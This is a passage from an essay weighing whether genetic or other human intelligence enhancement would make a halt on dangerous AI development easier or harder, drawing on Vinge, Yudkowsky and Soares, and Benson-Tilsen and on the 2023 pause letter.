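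Even the shortest version of the enhancement plan needs a halt of about 35 years, and people have struggled to agree on a much shorter one. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to *Future Shock*, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied within days that talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. The companies did not pause their training.

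Vinge doubted that any ban could last, because he thought automation gave countries and companies such an advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Benson-Tilsen's account suggests that a ban would be weakest against theorists working with ordinary computers. Over forty years, they might discover how to build powerful AI without a large data centre. Governments can detect the large data centres that train today's models by their chips, electricity and heat, but they would find these theorists much harder to detect.

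Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the world needs a halt whether or not anyone is enhanced, and that people who disagree about enhancement can still support one. Benson-Tilsen adds that augmentation might make a halt easier to keep. If millions of exceptionally able people were curing diseases and inventing new technology, fewer people would feel that they needed AI for those things. But this could help only after the enhanced people had grown up, so the halt would first have to last for decades without it.

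Support for some kind of pause has grown. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A pause of a few years would be well worth having because it might give ordinary researchers time to make AI safer, but it would end before any genetically enhanced child had finished school. Gene editing or implants for adults could fit into a shorter pause, but nobody knows whether either would work well enough.

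### Whether enhanced people would choose well

Human motives are an argument both for and against amplification. Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplification was clearly the safer approach, but could not. He wrote that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on ours. One of his reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

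Yudkowsky and Soares take the possibility of a power grab seriously. They would start with people who are already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution. This seems sensible for adult volunteers, but the strongest known methods work on embryos, and nobody can observe whether an embryo is altruistic.

Benson-Tilsen assumes instead that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be ethically fraught and probably impractical. Wide access should prevent a small group from gaining all the advantage, and would also strengthen the majority who want dangerous research stopped. But it means accepting that some enhanced people will want to build AI as fast as possible. Access would also be unequal at first if the treatment cost anything like the $100,000 that Benson-Tilsen has suggested for one method.

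Even well-meaning people might become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not the self-control. Researchers can measure IQ much more easily than judgement, so they are likely to improve IQ first. The first users might also be unusually reckless, since cautious families would wait. If these users formed a close community, they might share the same mistakes and admire one another too much to notice them.

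There is some evidence that intelligence alone does not lead people to work on the dangers of AI. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them do this work. Another reader thought the figure too high, but the observation would hold for a much smaller number. Many of these people may have judged the danger to be small, or may prefer other work. Either way, it would be optimistic to assume that enhanced people would choose differently. Benson-Tilsen was still thinking about the objection, but expected to conclude that enhancement remained valuable and that influencing other traits, for example through good parenting, also mattered.

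### How augmentation could increase the danger

Benson-Tilsen has also compiled the arguments on the other side, while doubting many of them. The most important is that extra intelligence would greatly speed up theoretical AI research, which depends on difficult ideas, but would speed up regulation much less, because regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds. Researchers might then find it easier to escape the rules.

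Alignment research also needs difficult ideas, but it may have more trouble building on them. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments and combine the successful ones. Alignment researchers cannot yet experiment on a superintelligence, and each new one has to understand why earlier proposals failed. Moderately able people can therefore contribute more to making AI powerful than to making it safe, which may depend on a few exceptional people. An enhancement that gave millions of people an extra 15 IQ points could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

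If alignment research is behind AI development, enhancement that speeds up both equally would not let alignment finish first. Suppose that researchers need 20 more years to build a dangerous AI and 40 to learn how to make it safe. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, the dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the safety method in 20, which is still too late. People would also have 10 fewer years to change course before the AI arrives. For the safety method to arrive first in this example, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AI.

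Benson-Tilsen replies that a society which directs its most able people into dangerous work already has a serious problem, and needs more intelligence to solve it. I agree that the problem is serious, but extra intelligence would not necessarily go into solving it. The same salaries and prestige that attract able people to AI companies would attract enhanced people too.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that more intelligent AI researchers would see the danger and stop. Some probably would, and their example might make it harder for others to continue. But a few who disagreed could restart the race, and they would be better at hiding their work than anyone regulators have dealt with so far. A halt would therefore also have to restrain the enhanced people once they grew up.
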